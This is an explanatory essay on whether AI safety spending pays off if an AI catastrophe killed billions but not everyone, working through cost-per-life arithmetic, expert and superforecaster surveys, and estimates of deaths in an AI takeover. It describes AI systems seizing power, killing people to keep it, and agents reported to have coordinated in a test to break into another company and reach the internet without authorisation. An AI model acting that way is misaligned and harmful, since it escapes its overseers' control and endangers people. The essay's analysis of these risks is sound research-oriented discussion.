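# Is AI safety work worth its cost if AI could kill billions but not everyone?

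## The argument and its terms

AI safety work is research, safeguards and policy meant to reduce the chance or the death toll of an AI catastrophe. Philosophers who argue for it have often based their case on the future generations that would be lost if AI killed everyone. Another argument is based only on people alive now. An AI catastrophe could kill billions of them, and their deaths might be reason enough to pay for the work, even if other people survived and rebuilt.

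In their chapter *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give two reasons to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. These catastrophes could kill billions of people, and they could also end humanity or permanently destroy civilization. They argue that the deaths alone warrant much more action than governments now take.

### What counts as a catastrophe

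A partial catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, a billion people or more, and leaves survivors. Extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by extinction or by a loss from which the survivors never recover. Shulman and Thornley take this last definition from the philosopher Toby Ord, and they point out that it excludes any event from which humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia.

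Partial and existential catastrophes overlap. A war that killed six billion people would be a partial catastrophe, and it would also be an existential one if the survivors never rebuilt. An existential catastrophe could, in principle, kill nobody. In an AI takeover, for example, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power from humans, who might then live on with no say in what happens. Using a probability from one debate in another therefore takes some care. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI causes either extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. That answer doesn't show how many deaths the respondents had in mind.

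Authors also set the lower threshold at different numbers of deaths. Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. The forecasting community Metaculus, whose figures they use for pandemics, uses a fall in population of at least 10% within five years, which today means about 800 million people. A 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, at a conference on global catastrophes, used 1 billion deaths. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic kills a billion people before 2100, five times the 2% chance given for one that causes extinction.

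### The premises and who has argued for them

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. There is a real chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills billions of the people now alive.
2. Safety work can lower that chance, or the number of deaths, by some fraction.
3. Saving lives by lowering a risk is worth as much as saving the same expected number of lives directly.
4. At the resulting cost per life, safety work compares well with other things that governments or donors pay for.
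5. So safety work is worth its cost.

A person can accept all of this without giving any weight to people not yet born, and without believing that AI would kill everyone. Most of the people who have made the argument set future generations aside but still talked about extinction.

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, is a partial exception. His 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. He set superintelligent machines aside as a danger that would need decades of further science. According to *The Big One*, a review by the law professor Parson (2007), Posner's best case for more spending came from an asteroid that would leave most people alive. The roughly $4 million then spent each year on the asteroid threat looked about right for a ten-kilometre asteroid, which would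 kill all 6 billion people then living but hits perhaps once in 100 million years. It looked far too low for a two-kilometre asteroid, which would kill 1.5 billion people and has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of hitting each year.

Part of the contrast came from Posner's odd choice to value a life at $50,000 for the larger asteroid and $2 million for the smaller. He thought lives should count for less when the annual risk falls below one in a million, but Parson found none of his reasons persuasive. The contrast remains even without a dollar value on life. On the same figures, the larger asteroid kills an expected 60 people a year and the smaller one 6,000. A less deadly event can matter more to people alive today if it is likely enough. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids of each size hit Earth, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

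Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, credits Posner with showing that some measures against extinction make sense even if only the present generation and the next one count. Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, extends the point to people who care only about their own communities or themselves. He surveys the known kinds of catastrophe, including AI, and concludes that people could probably reduce a large majority of the total risk without appealing to the far future. Most of these catastrophes could happen soon, so preventing them helps people soon. Many of the measures also have other benefits. For example, an AI system made reliably friendly to humanity could help with other social problems. His survey is qualitative, and he leaves it to later research to estimate what share of the risk each measure would remove.

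Shulman brought the case to a wider audience in October 2021, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. The rebroadcast, *#112 Classic episode* (2021), includes a short version of his calculation: US agencies already spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life, so the death of all Americans would be a $1.3 quadrillion disaster. In a later chapter, he and Thornley work out what a government should spend on that basis.

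The writer Scott Alexander (2022) put the argument bluntly in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He wrote that for anyone under about 50, unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He was mostly concerned with persuasion. Listeners who first have to accept a theory about their descendants in the year 30,000 may never consider whether the danger is real.

By May 2026, Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, had discussed the argument in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He reported that, in some calculations by the economist Charles Jones, spending 1% of GDP every year on reducing AI's existential risk is worthwhile even if future generations are valued at zero.

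### The arithmetic

The first three premises combine into a multiplication:

expected lives saved = chance of catastrophe × deaths if it happens × relative reduction bought

cost per life = cost of the programme ÷ expected lives saved

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill 4 billion people, soon enough that nearly all of them are alive today. Expected deaths are the chance times the toll, or 80 million. If a $10 billion programme of safety work cuts the risk by 1%, from 2% to 1.98%, it saves 800,000 expected lives at $12,500 each.

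These inputs are illustrations rather than estimates, and they make it easy to see the effect of changing one. If the chance is 0.2% instead of 2%, the cost per life rises to $125,000. If the catastrophe kills 1 billion people instead of 4 billion, it rises to $50,000. A programme that left the chance alone but cut the death toll by 1%, say through better emergency planning, would save as many lives in expectation as one that cut the chance by 1%.

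A "1% reduction" in risk can be relative or absolute. A 1% relative reduction takes the risk from 2% to 1.98%, a drop of 0.02 percentage points. Someone who read "1%" as a full percentage point, from 2% to 1%, would credit the programme with saving 40 million lives at $250 each, overstating its benefit fiftyfold. Published estimates are not always clear about whether a reduction is relative or absolute.

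Posner compared current spending with the whole expected loss from a disaster, without accounting for how much the spending would reduce the risk. Parson objected that this can mislead in either direction. If no available measure lowers a risk, the right amount to spend on those measures is zero, however terrible the disaster. If a cheap fix would remove the risk entirely, the right amount may be far less than the expected loss.

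The 800,000 "expected lives" saved in the example are an average, weighted by probability. The programme has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise kill 4 billion people. If it doesn't, it saves nobody. The third premise treats that gamble as equal in value to saving 800,000 people for certain, and some philosophers reject it for that reason.

The length of the forecast period also matters, because some people alive today will die of something else before any catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley correct for this using population projections, which imply that 6.45% of Americans now living will die of other causes within ten years. The correction hardly affects the result over a decade but greatly affects it over a century, so a forecast for "this century" will overstate the number of present people whom safety work could save.

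### Whose lives count

On the present-people view, only effects on people alive now count. It is a simple form of the person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody. In a Treasury lecture, Leigh explains that on this view extinction is terrible because it harms those already alive, but it does no harm to people who never come into being. Taken strictly, the view gives no weight even to a child born next year, and probably few people would accept that. It serves here as a hard case. If safety work is worth its cost to someone who ignores everyone unborn, the case for it should be stronger for someone who gives the unborn a little weight.

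Some evidence suggests that many people care little about lives distant in time. Baum cites a 1996 study by Johannesson and Johansson, whose respondents discounted lives saved 20 years ahead at 25% a year. At that rate, one life saved today is worth about 87 lives saved in 20 years. Baum uses such findings to explain why appeals to the far future often fail to persuade, but they are also a problem for the present-people argument. Someone who discounts that steeply will care little about an AI catastrophe in the 2040s, even one that kills people who are alive now, and Baum grants that near-future benefits may not be enough when the danger is decades away. The present-people view itself applies no such discount to the deaths of people alive today, even if they would die in 2046.

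Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future, including effects on people not yet born, are a main reason for choosing what to do now. In a comment under Alexander's post, the philosopher William MacAskill separates this from strong longtermism, which makes protecting future generations the key moral priority of our time. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* describes the strong version as the view that nothing about what people do now matters more than its effect on the far future. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base policy on strong longtermism. They object that many voters reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, and that this premise would have governments impose extreme sacrifices on the living for minuscule cuts in existential risk.

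Alexander gives an example in which a longtermist and someone who counts only the living would choose differently. One option saves 1 billion people from poverty for certain. The other prevents a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of happening and would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, so that person has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist would strongly prefer to prevent the war because of everyone who would never be born. Alexander doubts that such clean choices come up in practice. If 300 million people instead survived the war and rebuilt, the longtermist would lose much of the extra reason to prevent it, while the expected number of present lives saved would fall by only 3%.

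### Three senses of "justifies"

Suppose the premises hold and the $12,500 figure is right. Whether that justifies the spending depends on who is deciding, and what.

A government's cost-benefit test sets a threshold that any number of programmes can meet. Officials use the value of a statistical life, the amount a government treats as the worth of preventing one expected death, and they derive it from what people pay to lower small risks. If people will pay $4,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the value is $4 million. With that value, and counting every life in the world, the invented programme has a benefit-cost ratio of 320. The ratio would be much lower for a government that counted only its own citizens.

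A donor with a fixed sum has to rank the options. If a health charity saves a life for $5,000, the programme is the worse buy on the present-people view, even though it passed the government's test by a factor of three hundred. Conversely, a small country that counts only its own citizens might reasonably turn down a programme that a donor who counts everyone ought to fund.

Slowing AI down is a different kind of decision from spending money on safety, because the main loss would be the benefits AI would have brought people in the meantime, including some of the people the delay would protect. Baum counts giving up a technology such as AI among the measures that may need the far-future argument after all, because the sacrifice could be so large. MacAskill worries that people who care only about the present generation will want AI sooner once they see how much it could do for them. Shulman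 favours much more spending on catastrophic risks, yet 80,000 Hours' *2024 highlightapalooza* (2024) describes him as "strongly against efforts to pause AI research today". By contrast, Leigh's lecture cites an economic model by Growiec and Prettner in which, on some assumptions, a representative person would prefer that nobody ever develop transformative AI.

Slowing AI development could make sense even if the case for spending on safety is weak. If nobody knew of any research that lowered the risk, the $10 billion programme would be a waste of money, but that lack of knowledge could be a reason to develop AI more slowly.

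## How likely AI is to cause mass death

The hypothetical $10 billion programme saves a life for $12,500 only if the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 2%. Many people have estimated the chance of an AI disaster, but few have estimated the chance that AI kills a billion people or more. The most quoted figures are for extinction alone, or for extinction and a permanent loss of human control taken together. The closest match comes from forecasters who estimated the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years.

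### Ord's estimate and the 2022 tournament

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* put the existential risk from AI at 10% over the next century. Shulman and Thornley explain that he multiplied a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 by a 20% chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe. Both numbers are his own judgement. The 10% includes futures in which AI systems take over and most people survive.

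Shulman and Thornley nonetheless use the 10% figure for AI when they estimate the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine it with 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, and get at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. They note that the pandemic figure should be higher, because a plague could kill billions without destroying humanity's long-term potential. They don't lower the AI figure to exclude takeovers that kill few people, so it may be too high, although counting AI disasters from which humanity recovers would raise it.

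Other early estimates are also hard to convert into numbers of deaths. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities to estimate about a 14% chance that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause roughly $1 trillion of damage. A disaster could do that much damage without killing anyone.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about deaths directly. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants. Some were specialists in particular risks. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. One question was about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. A separate question was about extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote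 up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Group and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was more than five times as likely as extinction from AI, and AI experts thought it was four times as likely, so both groups saw most of the danger in disasters that would not kill everyone. Subtracting the median extinction forecast from the median catastrophe forecast gives rough estimates of 1.75% (superforecasters) and 9% (experts) for an AI catastrophe with survivors. One argument in the team discussions was that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI system would have little reason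 to make the effort to kill them.

The gap between the forecasts for catastrophe and extinction is wider among the forecasters who did best on the tournament's own measure. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1.82%, not far below the 2.13% for all superforecasters. They put the chance of extinction at only 0.088%, less than a quarter of the full group's figure. The top fifth of AI experts gave 3% and 0.24%, but that group had only five people. Predicting other people's opinions is also a different skill from predicting the future. Hadshar points out that superforecasters may have scored well because they are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

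For other dangers, the gap between the chances of catastrophe and extinction was much larger than for AI. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, nearly twice the figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. Someone who trusts these medians and counts only present people should worry more about nuclear war than about AI. Even so, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded compared with the other risks.

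The tournament was meant to change minds, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical ones at 0.12%.

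### The newest estimates

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about the same kind of event as in 2022, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, gives the overall medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* adds the answers experts gave when told to assume slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

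| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI remains a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

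These estimates are probably the best inputs for the present-people argument, because the question is about deaths, not disempowerment. But both groups place about three-fifths of the century's risk after 2050, so the 2050 column is a better guide than the 2100 column for someone who counts only present people. The 2% in the running example matches the expert median for 2050 and is a little over twice the superforecasters' median.

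Between 2022 and 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast for 2100 barely changed, but their median for 2030 rose tenfold, even though the time left had halved from eight years to four. The experts' median for 2100 fell from 12% to 5%. This may not mean that experts became less worried, because the 2022 and 2026 expert groups did not consist of the same people, and the 2022 figure came from only 30 experts.

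In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before that could happen.

The best-known survey of AI researchers includes a general question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which is broader than mass death. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reproduces the question. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the survey since 2016 and published the fourth round in September 2026. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*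 (2026), a Hungarian news report.

As in the 2022 round, the answers don't show how many deaths people had in mind. The chance of billions of deaths could be well below the figure, since disempowerment might account for most of it, or above it, since a disaster from which the survivors recovered would not count. AI Impacts also asks how good or bad the long-run effects of advanced AI will be, but those answers don't give a death toll either, because extinction is only one example of an "extremely bad" outcome.

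The sample has limits too. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. This is the newest large survey of AI researchers, but they answered in December 2024, so their answers are nearly two years old. AI Impacts also thinks that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

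Wording can change the answers a lot. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large. Answers to the extinction question varied less with wording. Its three versions all produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

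In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics say that framing a survey around the risk of catastrophe encourages the fear it sets out to measure. Karanam, of University College London, reports that when nearly 4,000 AI researchers described their concerns in their own words, most wrote about everyday problems with how people use AI and were not preoccupied with apocalypse. That result is compatible with the surveys, because a person can think a catastrophe has a 2% chance and still name something else as a main concern.

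Some surveys use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. The survey's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about 1/800 of the toll in the forecasting institute's question, and a financial crash could pass the $100 billion threshold without killing anyone.

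When Shulman and Thornley checked in 2025, Metaculus users gave a 33% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within a five-year period before 2100. They gave a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen would be the cause if this happened, which implies a 7.6% chance of such a fall from an engineered pathogen. Hadshar quotes an older Metaculus forecast of a 3.99% chance of a fall this large from an AI failure and a 1.9% chance of extinction from AI.

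A plague that someone designs with an AI system's help could count as a pathogen disaster, an AI disaster or both. The 2026 panel had the same difficulty classifying risks. If progress is rapid, the median expert expected a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Panellists who gave AI a larger share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while others treated the non-AI dangers as large and separate. For the value of safety work, whether the work could have prevented the deaths matters more than how they are classified.

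Some individuals give far higher numbers. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, called 10% not unreasonable but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*. A few months earlier, superforecasters had put the chance of a far less deadly event over a much longer period at less than 1%.

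### What the events of 2026 add

The panel answered before the summer's most discussed AI incident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Insider.gr reports that hundreds of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, coordinated to reach the open internet. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

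The break-in is good evidence that AI agents can act together outside their authorization and succeed against a real company. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt found that past mass killers could start large, copy themselves or coordinate. AI systems can copy themselves, and the summer's agents coordinated, which is one reason to expect AI to be dangerous. But breaking into computers is many steps away from killing hundreds of millions of people. The agents would need a weapon that works on that scale and a reason to use it, and people would have to fail to stop them.

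Biological capabilities bear more directly on the risk of mass death. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI systems have already helped scientists design new viruses, and Hinton lists such viruses among the ways AI could kill people. Developers require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a biological capability threshold, which is usually based on how much it could help someone make a weapon. To estimate how many people would die, a forecaster would also need to know how many people want to kill on such a scale, whether they could get the model and do the laboratory work, and how effective vaccines and quarantine would be.

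Some members of the 2026 panel took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They were explaining why a government might soon restrict a release, which is a much more modest prediction than a billion deaths. In March 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons that models which could evade human control were "on the horizon", according to the International Business Times. He was also describing capabilities, and he gave no probability or number of deaths.

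Panellists thought smaller AI disasters were far more likely than mass death. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Those figures are about 30 and 80 times, respectively, their figures for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in might reasonably raise the estimate for smaller disasters a lot and the estimate for mass death only a little. It could even lower the estimate for mass death if governments treat it as a warning and act.

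### Whether the forecasts are reliable enough to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Some probabilities come from records of similar events, as an insurer's figures for car accidents do, and others come from a well-tested theory of how the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither exists for AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements expressed as numbers. In their view, a government can't justify restrictive policies to its citizens on that basis.

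Much of the evidence supports doubts about these forecasts. Hadshar says there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. A good track record is also little evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters will probably see none of them happen, and so will someone who gives each a 0.01% chance. Their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, but their track records would probably not show which is more accurate. Two well-informed groups also argued for four months and hardly changed their estimates, which is another reason for doubt.

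Past disasters give some evidence of how often mass death occurs. Steinhardt counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population in under a decade, or about 2% a year. Deadlier events are rarer, roughly in proportion to their severity, so he estimates that events killing 10% have a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or about 5% over 25 years. The only two events on his list that were that deadly, the Plague of Justinian (about 15% of humanity) and the Black Death (about 27%), happened before 1500, so the 0.2% is an extrapolation from smaller disasters.

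All the events in Steinhardt's list were epidemics, wars or famines. He notes that none of the many technologies humans have developed has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, so AI's novelty alone is a poor reason to expect one. He worries because AI shares features with epidemics and armies. That seems sensible, but it doesn't establish how much AI adds to the 0.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept his whole history and still say that any figure for AI's contribution is a guess.

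### How low the chance could be

Shulman and Thornley have a different reply. They say that the estimates needn't be accurate, because it is often enough that "the risks exceed some low value". For the invented programme, that value is easy to find. It costs $10 billion and cuts the risk by 1% in relative terms. If the catastrophe would kill 4 billion people, then:

cost per life = $250 ÷ chance of catastrophe

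At a 2% chance, the programme costs $12,500 per expected life saved. A government that values a life at $4 million and counts everyone in the world would still fund it if the chance were only 0.00625%, or 1 in 16,000. Others would require a much higher chance. The forecasters' question also covers catastrophes that kill only about 800 million people, and with that toll the chance would have to be five times as high. The table gives the lowest chance at which the programme is still worth its cost, assuming that Americans are about 4% of humanity and would make up the same share of the deaths.

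| Who is deciding | 4 billion deaths | 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A government that counts every life at $4 million | 0.006% | 0.03% |
| A US government that counts only Americans at $4 million | 0.16% | 0.8% |
| A donor who could save a life elsewhere for $5,000 | 5% | 25% |

The superforecasters' 0.1% for 2030 is high enough to justify the spending for the government that counts everyone, whether 800 million or 4 billion people would die, but too low for the government that counts only Americans. Their 0.88% for 2050 is high enough for both governments, though only just for the second if 800 million people would die. On almost any of these medians for 2050, the donor should give the $10 billion to the health charity. The exception is the experts' 5% under rapid progress, at which the donor would break even if 4 billion people would die.

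The lower-bound reply works well for a government that counts everyone. Steinhardt's figures imply about a 2% chance of a 10% die-off in an ordinary decade. If AI added even a sixtieth of that risk, the programme would be worth its cost at the lower death toll. Claiming that AI adds less would take a lot of confidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a lower bound of 1 in 16,000 is also a probability estimate, and that nobody has derived it from data. That is a fair warning, since someone will always give such odds to an imaginary disaster. But being unsure of a probability is different from thinking it is close to zero. Suppose a person is 90% confident that the chance of catastrophe is 0.001%, which is too low for the programme to pass, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 2%. Expected deaths depend on the average of the two, which is about 0.2%, or 200 times the figure the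 person thinks most likely. For the average to fall below 1 in 16,000, the person would have to give the 2% estimate less than about a 1 in 380 chance of being right. The weakness of this reasoning is that a few people with extreme views can greatly change the average. Giving just 1% weight to a 10% estimate adds 0.1 percentage points, which is enough by itself for the programme to pass when the government counts everyone.

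The reply also assumes that $10 billion would cut the risk by 1%. If it cut the risk by only 0.001%, every threshold in the table would be a thousand times higher, and even the government that counts everyone would need the chance of mass death to be about 6% to justify the spending. Showing that safety work is worth its cost therefore requires a lower bound on how much it reduces the danger, as well as a lower bound on the danger itself.

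The reply is much weaker as a case for slowing AI down. A long delay could cost far more than $10 billion, so it matters a great deal whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, and the forecasters have not been able to settle that. Someone who believes 0.1% and someone who believes 10% could both support the $10 billion programme but disagree completely about a pause.

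## How many people would die, and who would survive

The running example assumes that an AI catastrophe would kill 4 billion people. The forecasts cover too wide a range of death tolls to be much help in checking that number. Another way to check it is to ask what would stop the deaths in each kind of disaster. After an AI takeover, the number of survivors would depend mostly on the AI systems' goals. After a pandemic or a nuclear war, it would depend more on how spread out people were, whether they had food and how well they responded.

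### Deaths in an AI takeover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems take over, about 50% of the people now alive would die on average, and that there is about a 25% chance that everyone would die. He warns that the topic is very speculative. He also counts people as dead if they are changed so much without their consent that they effectively become someone else.

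AI systems might kill large numbers of people to win power or to keep it. Once in power, they might expand industry so fast that they boil the oceans or strip the planet of living things for energy and material. They might also want people dead for its own sake, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in their training. Greenblatt thinks this last cause is unlikely. His figures are:

| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Average share of people killed |
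|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| Winning and keeping power, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% |
| AI systems that want people dead | 4% | No figure, but an 8% chance of many deaths |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, or roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt estimates that all the causes together kill about 35% of people. The total is then:

deaths where nobody survives = 25% × 100% = 25% of humanity

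deaths where some people survive = 75% × 35% ≈ 26% of humanity

expected deaths ≈ 51% of humanity

About half of the expected deaths therefore happen in worlds with survivors. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a takeover would kill 4.2 billion in expectation, close to the 4 billion in the running example. Greenblatt doesn't show how he got the 35%, but combining his estimates for the separate causes gives about the same number if the causes are independent.

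The 35% is an average over very different outcomes. His figures for industrial expansion give a 10% chance that it kills a large share of people but not everyone. These cases add about 7 percentage points to expected deaths, which implies that they kill about 70% of humanity on average. The milder cases, which make up 75% of the total, also add about 7 points, so they kill about 9% of humanity on average. That is roughly 770 million people, slightly too few to count as a partial catastrophe.

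### Why a weak motive to spare people might be enough

Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on whether AI systems would have any reason to keep people alive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that a system with no interest in humans would destroy them. Living things contain energy it could use, and if it captured the Sun's output instead, Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival to it, and killing them would be easier than guarding against that. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply once people had cars. Many of those left are alive because some people like having them around.

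The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under Soares's essay that a takeover could well kill billions, but that the chance was more like 50% than 99%. He wanted Soares to consider the resources an AI system would need to spare people, which he guessed were between a billionth and a trillionth of what it could eventually use. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would pay more than that for many goals they barely care about, including the good treatment of fictional characters. An AI system with similarly messy preferences might care at least that much about the civilization that made it.

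Greenblatt makes a similar argument. Protecting people would probably delay an industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would matter little to a system that expects to use the resources of many galaxies. Even a system that cared nothing for humans might spare them if others, such as aliens it met later, would reward it for doing so. Some of the proposed trades are stranger because the parties never communicate and act only on predictions of what the other would do.

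He puts the chance of at least a weak motive at 85%, and the chance that a weak motive would fail to protect people at 20%. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, or about a 70% chance that people are safe from industrial expansion. He then allows for a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which cuts the failure rate to about 15% and raises the result to 72%. Finally, he adjusts for the possibility that some AI systems might not want rapid expansion at all, which leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

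A weak motive to spare humans could fail for several reasons. An impatient AI system might treat even a month's delay as a large loss. If several systems were racing one another, any that slowed down for humans might lose much of its share. A system might also never act on a motive this weak, just as people and organisations often neglect things they hardly care about. And a system with a motive just strong enough to keep people alive might leave them in shelters while the oceans boiled.

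An AI system would have a stronger reason to kill people when seeking power than when expanding industry, because killing them could determine whether it succeeds. Going a few days faster hardly changes the total resources available, but it could decide which of two competing systems gets them. A system that cared very slightly about humans would still kill them if that noticeably improved its chances of winning. Greenblatt thinks only a strong motive to spare people would greatly reduce those deaths. Christiano considered conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

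Soares replied that he expects one system to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which would keep any such conflict short. He also thinks that making an AI system care about humans even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He granted that a system might care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it would then build an improved imitation of humanity, and he counts that outcome as killing everyone. So he and Christiano disagree partly about what a system with a weak preference would do.

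A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AI systems would care even a little at only 10–15%, rather than 85%. Using that figure lowers the chance that people are safe from industrial expansion from about 70% to about 10%. No experiment has shown which estimate is closer to the truth for systems powerful enough to take over. In a comment under Soares's essay, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people, and he later lowered this to 20%.

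Soares has not softened his view much. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They add that the book's title is a warning and doesn't express complete certainty.

Christiano said he hadn't thought about the question very much, but he called the chance of billions dead "unacceptably high whether it's 10% or 50% or 90%". The running example supports him, at least for a government that counts everyone. If the 2% is the chance of a takeover, and only one takeover in ten kills 4 billion people, the $10 billion programme still returns 32 times its cost. The difference between 10% and 90% would matter much more to a donor choosing between causes.

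Another reason Soares and Greenblatt treat the death toll as secondary is that a takeover would deprive humanity of most of its future even if everyone survived. On the present-people view, that loss matters only through its effect on people now alive. Another participant in the exchange under Soares's essay pointed out that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Anyone who tells them that everyone will almost certainly die therefore needs good evidence.

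### Whether outcomes cluster at the extremes

John Clark Levin, who has written a reply to Greenblatt, expects either few deaths or extinction. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills fewer than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or keeps a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%.

Levin doubts that people would do nothing while industry made Earth uninhabitable. They would fight, and either they would beat the AI system early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He also argues that defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals hold down deaths in an epidemic until they run out of capacity, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He compares the result to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes have just the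 right force to kill half the passengers.

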